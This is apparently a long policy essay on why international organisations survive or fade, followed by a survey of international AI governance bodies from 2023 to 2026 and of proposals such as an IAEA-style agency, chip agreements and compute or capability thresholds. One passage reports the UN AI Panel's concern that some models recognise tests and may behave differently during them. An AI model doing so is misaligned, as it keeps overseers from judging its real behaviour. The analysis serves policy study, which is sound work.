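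Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later article, *What kills international organisations?* (2020), argues that outside shocks are a leading immediate cause of their death. About 27% of organisations ended between 1939 and 1949, but only 9% between 1968 and 1978. Wars affected technical bodies less than others, though the Great Depression affected them slightly more. The article suggests, but does not test, that technical bodies may instead be vulnerable to new technology that makes their services obsolete. The International Tin Council may be an example. Its members tried to keep tin prices up, but new technology cut the demand for tin in the early 1980s, and the council closed in 1990.

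In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) examined whether flexible design helps international organisations survive. For a sample of 150, they recorded whether the founding treaty let members withdraw, worded the mandate loosely, provided for amendment or expiry, and allowed majority votes, and whether the secretariat had more than 50 staff. By 2014, 36 had ceased to exist outright, 16 had been replaced by successors and 9 had been absorbed into other bodies.

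Flexibility had no significant effect on survival, except in the case of majority voting. Organisations that allowed majority votes were more likely to die in their first years than those that needed consensus, but less likely to die after about ten. The clearest predictor of survival was a large secretariat. Only four organisations with more than 50 staff had died. Three of them, including the League of Nations, ended because of enormous political shocks. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, closed because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing with it.

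The measure of flexibility is too coarse to show that amendment procedures don't matter. A treaty got the same score whether its amendments needed acceptance by forty parliaments or took effect unless enough governments objected. The 1960 shipping convention and its 1974 replacement would both have scored as flexible, although no amendment to the first ever entered into force. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge a different weakness in the finding on staff, which is that governments may give large staffs to the organisations they already mean to keep.

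Their model also found no significant effect from wars between members or from economic decline, which seems to contradict Eilstrup-Sangiovanni. But with only 36 deaths in the sample, the model could easily have missed a real effect. A war between two members in a given year is also a much smaller shock than a world war.

International organisations usually survive losing members. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) compared withdrawals with deaths across 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. An ordinary member's departure had no significant effect, and neither did several departures at once. When a founding member left, the risk of death the next year was about five times higher, although some founders were leaving organisations that were already failing.

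Departures by economically powerful states were associated with an organisation's survival. The estimate is so extreme that it probably means only that no organisation died in the year after such a departure, but over a longer period, 44 of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member survived. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency in the 1990s, the agency lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and reorganised, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms.

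*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that states withdrew from organisations 387 times between 1914 and 2022, and about half of them later returned. Withdrawals averaged three or four a year, with no recent rise. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the UN (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). The scale is unprecedented, but only a handful of the 66 are formal intergovernmental organisations, and the United States belongs to about 90 of those. Past withdrawals may be a poor guide to this one, particularly for small bodies that relied on American money.

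### Why survival is a poor guide to relevance

The ITU, founded in 1865 and still running, is one of the great successes in these datasets. It counts as fully alive even in the years when it lost influence over telephone charges to national regulators and over computer networks to the internet's engineers. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 members and 13 staff according to Debre and Dijkstra, also counts as alive, though its members now make their newest export controls elsewhere.

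An organisation can end without having failed to adapt. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni lists the radio-telegraph union as ending in 1932, when governments successfully reformed it by merging it into the new ITU. Many of the 61 organisations with successors may be similar cases, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that replacing an organisation may be a way to get round members who block its reform. If so, some of the most adaptable regimes are listed as having ended.

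Governments also keep organisations for reasons that have little to do with results, and those reasons would apply to ineffective organisations too. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that only 10% of major organisations had died, against 33% of minor ones. The reasons it gives include that a replacement is costly and uncertain, that staff and like-minded governments defend the organisation, and that members can find new uses for what they have already built, as they did with NATO after the Cold War.

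Even a better measure of activity, such as Gray's count of meetings and output, would miss treaties that have no secretariat, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Researchers can judge whether an institution changed a single government decision, such as the American limit on 5G signals, but nobody has done this for hundreds of organisations.

### Procedure or power

Realists, who see power as the main force in international politics, have a simpler explanation for the table. They argue that powerful governments create institutions to serve their interests and drop those that no longer do. On this view, slow procedures are a symptom of those interests rather than the cause of an institution's decline. Governments accept quick procedures on subjects where they don't mind losing, insist on a veto where they do, and get round any procedure when they want something badly enough.

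Much of the history suggests that adaptation depended more on members' interests than on formal procedures. After Chernobyl, governments negotiated a treaty on notifying one another of nuclear accidents within months. The Wassenaar lists changed every year under a consensus rule until one member's interests changed in 2022. The UN's cyber experts failed to agree in 2017 but succeeded in 2021, still working by consensus. In 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, then dropped the threat after winning better terms on postal rates.

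The Rhine and Danube commissions managed shipping on major European rivers and had far more authority than most organisations of their time. The Danube commission could collect tolls, borrow money and issue binding regulations without its members' approval. Germany renounced both commissions in 1936 and declared the Danube commission dissolved in 1940. After the war, the Soviet Union controlled most of the Danube and replaced the old regime with its own, while the Western Allies controlled the Rhine and kept its commission, which still operates. The Danube commission's unusual powers had helped it through earlier crises, including near-bankruptcy in 1866, but could not save it from a hostile great power. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that the interests of powerful states often decide which institutions survive a major war.

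The best evidence that procedure affects whether regimes adapt comes from shipping. In 1974 governments changed the default so that safety amendments would take effect unless enough governments objected, and amendments then began taking effect on schedule. The subject and most of the members stayed the same, and nobody has found a sudden change in what governments wanted. Few governments opposed these amendments, as a realist could point out, but the default should matter most in such cases, because inertia is then the main obstacle.

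Powerful governments also behave as if procedure matters. In London in 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia tried to switch the emissions plan from tacit to explicit acceptance. They would have had little reason to do so if the outcome had depended only on power.

To separate the effects of procedure from those of interests, researchers need cases where one changed and the other did not. The shipping amendments come close to a change in procedure alone, and the Wassenaar lists to a change in interests alone. Researchers could also compare how two bodies with different rules handled the same dispute. The chemical weapons investigations in Syria come close to this, since Russia could veto them in the Security Council but not in the OPCW. Archives could help as well. If power explains everything, records should show that governments chose slow procedures because they expected to lose votes.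 If negotiators mostly copied the procedure from an earlier treaty, as drafters often do, then some of the delay was unintended.

The IAEA's response to Iraq's secret nuclear program partly supports the realists. The program's discovery frightened governments, and that fear, rather than any change in procedure, led the agency's board to confirm a power the agency already had. Procedure then limited how far the reform went, because each state could choose not to join the Additional Protocol.

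The history of the ozone treaty gives more support to the procedural explanation. The 1992 adjustment soon bound all the parties, while some stayed out of the amendment from the same meeting for years. The comparison isn't perfect, because developing countries had different interests in the two decisions. But the treaty's expert panels also changed what governments wanted, which the realist account tends to treat as fixed before the meeting.

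On balance, interests seem to decide whether governments make a change at all. Procedure affects how soon the change comes, whom it binds, and whether it happens inside the institution. An institution can therefore lose relevance because of its procedures even when the strongest states get the rule they want, as the Wassenaar Arrangement has.

### Failed proposals and quiet successes

Scholars tend to study institutions that became famous, which distorts comparisons between those that adapted and those that did not. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni complains that there are many studies of why NATO outlived the Cold War but few of the alliances that did not. Hardly anyone writes about the International Secretariat for the Unification of Pharmacological Terms, which nine governments founded in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs. The First World War stopped its work before it was properly established,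 and the World Health Organization took over the job after 1948.

Most of the cases in the table became well known through a disaster, a long dispute or a collapse, so routine changes that worked are missing, such as most of the shipping amendments since 1974. That makes institutions look slower than they usually are. Proposals that never reached a negotiating mandate are also missing, because they leave little trace beyond a few speeches and working papers. That makes vetoes look less harmful than they are, since a government that knows its proposal would be vetoed may never make it.

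A third distortion can make fast procedures look more effective than they are. Negotiators mostly grant them for subjects that look technical and uncontroversial, so the procedures would have a good record even if they made no difference. The emissions dispute is a useful test because a quick procedure had to handle a subject on which governments were deeply divided.

A fairer study would cover every amendment that governments proposed in a few organisations over several decades, including those they dropped before a vote. Researchers would record each government's initial position, then compare proposals that had similar support but went through different procedures. The IMO would be a good starting point because it has used both explicit and tacit acceptance and its members submit their proposals in writing.

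## International bodies for AI, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI is missing from that comparison because governments have hardly any common rules on it to update. Since November 2023 they have mostly held meetings and published reports. Of the seven main initiatives in the table, only the Council of Europe convention creates legal duties, and only for states that ratify it.

| Body | Who takes part | How often it acts | What it can decide |
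|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | About once a year | Joint statements, voluntary promises |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | Occasional joint tests | Shared testing methods |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, with advisers from some 30 countries | Yearly, with interim updates | Nothing, it reviews evidence |
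| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify, from any region | Conferences of the parties | Recommendations, and amendments that every party must accept |
| OECD reporting scheme | Companies that volunteer | Yearly | Nothing, it publishes their answers |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Yearly report, with short briefs | Nothing, it reviews evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, companies and others | Up to two days a year | A summary by its two chairs |

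### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Delegates also commissioned a scientific report, and several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model it could not keep below them. Most published theirs by the deadline, which was the following summit. But each company set its own thresholds, and the summits have no staff to check them. In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the sixteen, dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally.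 The New Delhi summit, held that month, had no procedure for objecting.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, France widened the agenda to include jobs, energy and public services. About sixty countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. India's summit a year later concentrated on access and development. More than eighty countries, this time including the United States, endorsed its non-binding declaration. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

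Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the AI summits lost focus because more governments came to care about AI and stopped going along with Britain's concentration on safety, which France then dropped. The summit format made this easy, because each host chooses the subjects and nobody is responsible for following up on what companies promised the previous host.

The national institutes have been steadier. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, other governments followed, and in November 2024 ten of these bodies formed a network. China is not a member. In a joint test, several institutes ran the same evaluation on the same model, often in different languages. An early exercise showed that small differences in set-up could change the results, which matters for any rule that relies on test scores.

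Most of the institutes' influence is still national. An institute can examine an unreleased model because a company has an agreement with that institute's government, and other members of the network have no right to the results. Priorities have also shifted. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the network dropped "safety" from its title. Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, reports that participants in a discussion of that summer's meetings generally wanted independent evaluators beyond the institutes and more data on how people use AI.

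### Two sets of reports and a treaty

The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government (2024) published an interim version on 17 May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Within months of the first full report, the writers decided that a yearly edition was too slow. They issued two short updates in 2025, one in October on what models could do and one in November on safeguards. No other body in the table has changed its procedure so quickly. The experts could make this change without a vote because their reports are not binding.

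In October 2023 the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, opened a questionnaire based on the code, in which companies describe how they identify risks, test models, protect them from theft and handle incidents. About twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, answered in the first round, and the OECD published their answers. Nobody checks the answers, and a developer with something to hide can decline to take part. The yearly reports under the biological weapons convention have the same weakness, although governments have at least promised to send them.

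The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Its parties must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's rules or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty leaves out national defence, lets governments exempt national security, and mostly does not cover research on systems not yet in use.

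The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council members. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but a year later nobody had ratified it. Its broad wording should last because it refers to effects on people's rights rather than to a kind of software. Amending it would be slow because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect, a stricter condition than the one that blocked the shipping amendments of the 1960s.

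### The UN Panel and its first report

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members decided to create a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. They took eleven more months to agree on the terms, which they adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) provides for a panel of forty experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or employer. Each year the panel writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report summarizing existing research. The resolution restricts both bodies to non-military uses of AI, so they will probably be of little help to diplomats negotiating on autonomous weapons.

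In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although two of the members are American. The Panel first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

Four months is very fast for such a body. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to produce an assessment and its biodiversity panel about three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help choose the questions for those two panels, review the drafts and approve the summaries, but the AI Panel has no such stage. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have more say, but rich countries resisted any channel for political influence.

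This made the Panel faster but may have reduced its authority, because a government finds it harder to dismiss a summary it has approved line by line. The Panel is also not fully independent, since four of its forty members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the Panel has not shown how it secures its independence.

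The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, they may be too late to act. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, with the added problem that the measuring instruments are wearing out. The Panel gave several reasons:

- Companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share.
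- Models may have memorised the answers to published tests during training.
- The best models now get nearly full marks on more and more tests, which therefore cannot tell a very capable model from a better one.
- Some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it.
- AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, need tests of the whole system they work in, and few organisations have paid to build these.

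The Panel thought the problem serious but manageable. It recommended harder tests in realistic settings, better methods for looking inside models, and monitoring after release, including reports of serious incidents. It also counted more than forty types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found that their users rarely measure whether the instruments work.

### Geneva, July 2026

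The Panel's co-chairs presented the report to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 from nearly 170. On either count, the Dialogue was far more inclusive than the summits. The Panel cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

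Participants disagreed on what the problem was. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* reports that in written submissions beforehand, governments prioritized building their own capacity, while companies, academics and campaigners mostly prioritized safety. EJIL: Talk! notes that the EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on human rights law, while the main bloc of developing countries and China did not mention human rights at all. Many speakers called for some coordination of rules, but few could name a forum that would keep AI from becoming a threat to peace. The EJIL: Talk! article suggests that access to the technology was the only theme on which the meeting could produce real commitments.

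The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. Its product is a summary by the two chairs, published in September. The chairs reported some convergence on broad points, such as the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, but wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

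China is meanwhile developing its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025 with headquarters in Shanghai. Wyckoff sees in this an ambition to build an alternative set of institutions. China's summer conference produced a statement that AI must always stay under human control and that leading companies should develop it prudently, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Few Western governments would object to either point, but they would disagree with China over who runs the forum.

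### Doublings and deadlines

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

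At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two. The longest horizon that METR reported for a public model was 27 hours. If the trend held, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, after one year, and about 2,700 hours, or well over a year's work, after two.

The General Assembly can use a review in September 2027, about two years after it created the UN bodies, to decide whether and how they continue. The Panel's members, however, serve for three years. The new mandate on autonomous weapons runs for two years. The table shows how far time horizons would grow during these periods, at METR's latest rate and at the older rate of one doubling every seven months that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025.

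| Step | Time | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's first meeting to its report | 4 months | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| UN resolution to the Panel's report | 10 months | 7-fold | 3-fold |
| One annual report to the next | 12 months | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| UN resolution to the review | About 2 years | 100-fold | 11-fold |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the estimated doubling time. Small differences compound, so anyone who quotes the hundredfold figure should also quote the elevenfold one. METR's measurements also have wide margins of error. For the January 2026 version of the test, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

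The tasks are also skewed towards work that computers can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, the researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared projections from benchmark scores with company data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI reported for work inside the company, and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. Work inside a company is messier and harder to score than a test, so neither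 measure is conclusive.

Risk depends on which tasks a model can do, who can use it, and what safeguards its developer and possible victims have, so even a perfect time horizon would not measure it. A model could become ten times better at long programming jobs without helping a poisoner at all, while a much smaller gain in certain areas of virology could increase risk more.

Rapid growth does not always call for new rules, either. A duty to report serious incidents applies equally to a model that works for 27 hours and one that works for 2,700, just as the ban on biological weapons has covered fifty years of new biology, but a rule tied to a particular test score would need constant revision. The calculation does show how quickly a written description goes out of date. In July the Panel cited a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks. By November METR's latest estimate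 was outside that range.

### Where the decisions of 2026 were made

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, the day the UN published the Panel's report. An executive order in June also called for a voluntary scheme to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis on the legal website Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that officials were refusing to release details of the scheme.

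The withdrawal lasted nineteen days. No international body could have acted so quickly, but other governments had no say in it, and without published criteria they cannot tell which models Washington would stop next.

On 19 November a US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to get round earlier export limits. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that one of these developers, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to those data centres completely. If the sources are right, the rule could slow a leading developer more than anything agreed at the four summits.

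Companies made other decisions themselves. The Panel observed that leading developers had begun to restrict models that crossed the developers' own risk thresholds, without standard tests or outside checks. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after it fell short in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment.

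That decision was also quick, but its effect may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. In September, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down until safety work could catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company backed the idea without working out the details. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, so a longer pause would probably need an agreement, and nobody has yet chosen a forum to negotiate one.

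The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun talking directly. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. In Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but did not describe any. China stressed in its account that AI must always stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but the statements published after the talks did not include this. Such talks can at least cover military uses, which the UN's AI bodies are not allowed to discuss.

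### Atrophy, youth or a different job

None of the seven bodies made the important decisions of 2026, but an institution has atrophied only if it also used to matter more. That rules out the UN Panel, which is nine months old and has never had any decisions to make, and a convention that started with no parties. The summits come closest to atrophy, because companies accepted a specific promise with a deadline in Seoul and the two summits since then have mostly produced broad statements. But summits still bring leaders together, and a new host could narrow the agenda again as easily as France widened it.

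None of this would surprise Leicht, who argues that standing institutions for AI were unlikely to work because the United States needs little from other countries, compliance checks would expose secrets that the United States and China both guard, and governments keep changing their minds about what AI is for while their diplomats negotiate. Leicht expects binding deals to come out of crises, as the 1922 treaty on naval forces and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme did. The direct talks between Washington and Beijing and the American vote against the Panel's members both fit this argument fairly well.

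But Leicht also wants governments to prepare for those crises by reaching a similar understanding of AI and having workable texts ready. The Panel and the International AI Safety Report help with the shared understanding. The Panel found that even in rich countries, most governments lack the technical staff to follow the subject. Without a common account, their ministers would have to rely on what companies and the two leading powers tell them.

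The ozone treaty shows how valuable expert evidence can be. Its expert panels strongly influenced governments, partly because the parties could change the limits at their next meeting. But the AI Panel reports to a Dialogue that can only discuss the Panel's findings. The Panel also has less evidence to work with than the ozone experts had, because it may only review existing research and companies keep much of the best evidence to themselves.

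Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company said that publishing it could help other developers move faster, which is a fair reason and may often apply. METR could at least describe what was missing. A UN panel has no right to see such material, and is in much the same position as nuclear inspectors before 1991, who could check only what governments declared.

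The bodies that supply evidence do a different job from a regulator, and they do it quickly by international standards. How much their work matters depends on whether they get better access and whether anyone with power uses the results. Getting the results used will probably be harder. Nighat Dad, a former UN adviser on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies and their host governments can slow AI down.

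At a review in September 2027, the UN General Assembly can extend the Panel and the Dialogue, change their terms or let them lapse. Before that, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May, where the Panel is due to present its first full report. The ambassadors must also hold talks among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities, which the first Dialogue did not include. The results will go to the review. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for developing countries at the UN, told Stokel-Walker that a review in 2027 or 2028 is the only point at which governments could give the bodies "more teeth". He added that any member can propose a separate resolution on AI before then, as the United States and China have both done.

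## Proposals for AI rules that can keep up

In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an agency like the IAEA to oversee the most capable AI systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Diplomats, lawyers and companies have since proposed many other treaties and bodies. Most of these proposals borrow a mechanism from an older regime, whose history gives some idea of how the mechanism would work for AI.

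### Inspectors and embedded evaluators

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of which discuss an agency modelled on the IAEA. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments first regulate their own developers, for example by approving large training runs in advance and collecting reports on how data centres are used. An International AI Agency would then monitor these national systems and make them consistent. Its staff would mostly check regulators, as ICAO's auditors do in aviation, so the agency would resemble a nuclear inspectorate less than the phrase "IAEA for AI" suggests.

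*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass audits of the model, their information security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause.

Hatz collects the usual objections to copying the IAEA. Software is easy to copy and hard to monitor, unlike uranium, which inspectors can weigh. Private companies build AI, and they move faster than an agency could. Governments have had no shared shock like Hiroshima to make them agree on the danger. The IAEA has also struggled to enforce its rules. Hatz also cites a more hopeful study by Mauricio Baker, who concluded that checking AI treaties could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if inspectors focused on chips and governments developed the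 methods in advance.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes this one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and audits, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Evaluators inside a company might notice what it leaves out of its reports, which IAEA inspectors before 1991 had little chance of doing. But a company that invites its own evaluators can restrict what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. A law would have to settle what evaluators may tell the government.

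### A non-proliferation agreement for chips

Belfield proposes backing up the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. The proposal is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the threat of losing access to them would give countries some incentive to comply.

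The United States tried something like this in 1946, when it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. In one of the studies Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were equally vulnerable to each other's weapons and both wanted to keep other countries from getting them. The United States and China do not yet see AI in that way.

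American rules already restrict China's access to the best chips, so Beijing would lose little by staying out of such an agreement. Relaxing those restrictions would be the obvious inducement, but Amodei wants Washington to keep them, even though he also wants it to coordinate with China on safety. Other scholars would instead offer a share in the benefits of AI, which might satisfy countries that were never going to build frontier models but probably would not be enough for China.

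Chips are also harder to inspect than uranium. They are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can run it with far fewer chips than it took to train. Physics has kept the IAEA's figure for a bomb's worth of uranium usable for decades, but the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling.

### What a rule should measure

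California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses "systemic risk". Legislators liked training compute because larger training runs had generally produced more capable models, and because it is a number. *Beyond the Threshold*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that whether a run used 10^26 operations has a definite answer, whereas people can argue endlessly over test scores and intentions.

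On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and a rule that relied only on the 10^26 threshold would miss them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", which happens when a rule relies on a stand-in for the real concern and the stand-in stops working.

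The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to check. Outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's figures, and the companies keep such figures secret from competitors. An inspector would need the companies' records or some way to monitor the chips.

Since June, Anthropic has favoured lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish thinks this could affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. The change would help for a while. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. If they cut it to a sixth every year, that would happen in about fifteen months.

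According to Maas's *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, American officials revised the threshold for a "supercomputer" six times because ordinary computers kept overtaking it. The threshold rose from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million in 2001. The US government could make these changes alone, but a member of a treaty could not.

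Lower thresholds are also harder to enforce. A chip that completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second completes about 3.5 × 10^21 in a hundred days. Finishing a 10^26 run in that time takes about 29,000 such chips, which might draw 40 megawatts with cooling. A 10^25 run takes 2,900 chips and about 4 megawatts, like many ordinary data centres. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because dangerous training might soon fit on clusters nobody monitors. Someone replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the largest may have used more compute.

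Rules could instead depend on what a model does in tests, which is closer to what people worry about. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar at the Institute for Law & AI, favours something like this in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay by the Singapore law professor Simon Chesterman, Maas is sceptical of banning AI techniques, most of which have good uses as well as bad, and would focus on capabilities.

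Tests are harder to agree on than they sound. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The safety document for its newest model, dated the day before, said that the model had not met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because the company based the filing on what it expected of future models. But a regulator would have had to choose which one counted. METR, which had far better access than most regulators have, found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

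In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures. Pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will be, but it does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to write code and solve problems. A company could respect the limit and put more effort into the second stage, much as the 1972 limits on missile launchers left room for more warheads.

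Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research is automated, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measures track the pace of progress more closely, but only someone inside the company can check them.

A ban on using AI for particular purposes would last longest. If governments banned the use of AI to make nerve agents, for example, they would not have to rewrite the rule for each new model. But the developer of a general-purpose model can almost always point to a peaceful purpose. This kind of rule works against misuse but does little to prevent accidents, because nobody intends to lose control of a system.

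| Basis of the rule | How outsiders could check it | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Company records, monitoring of chips and power | A year or two |
| Pretraining loss | Testing the unreleased model on an agreed text | Unclear, and it misses the second stage |
| Tested capability | Evaluators with access to the model | Months for a test score, longer for an ability described in words |
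| Purpose | Investigating documents and conduct | Decades |

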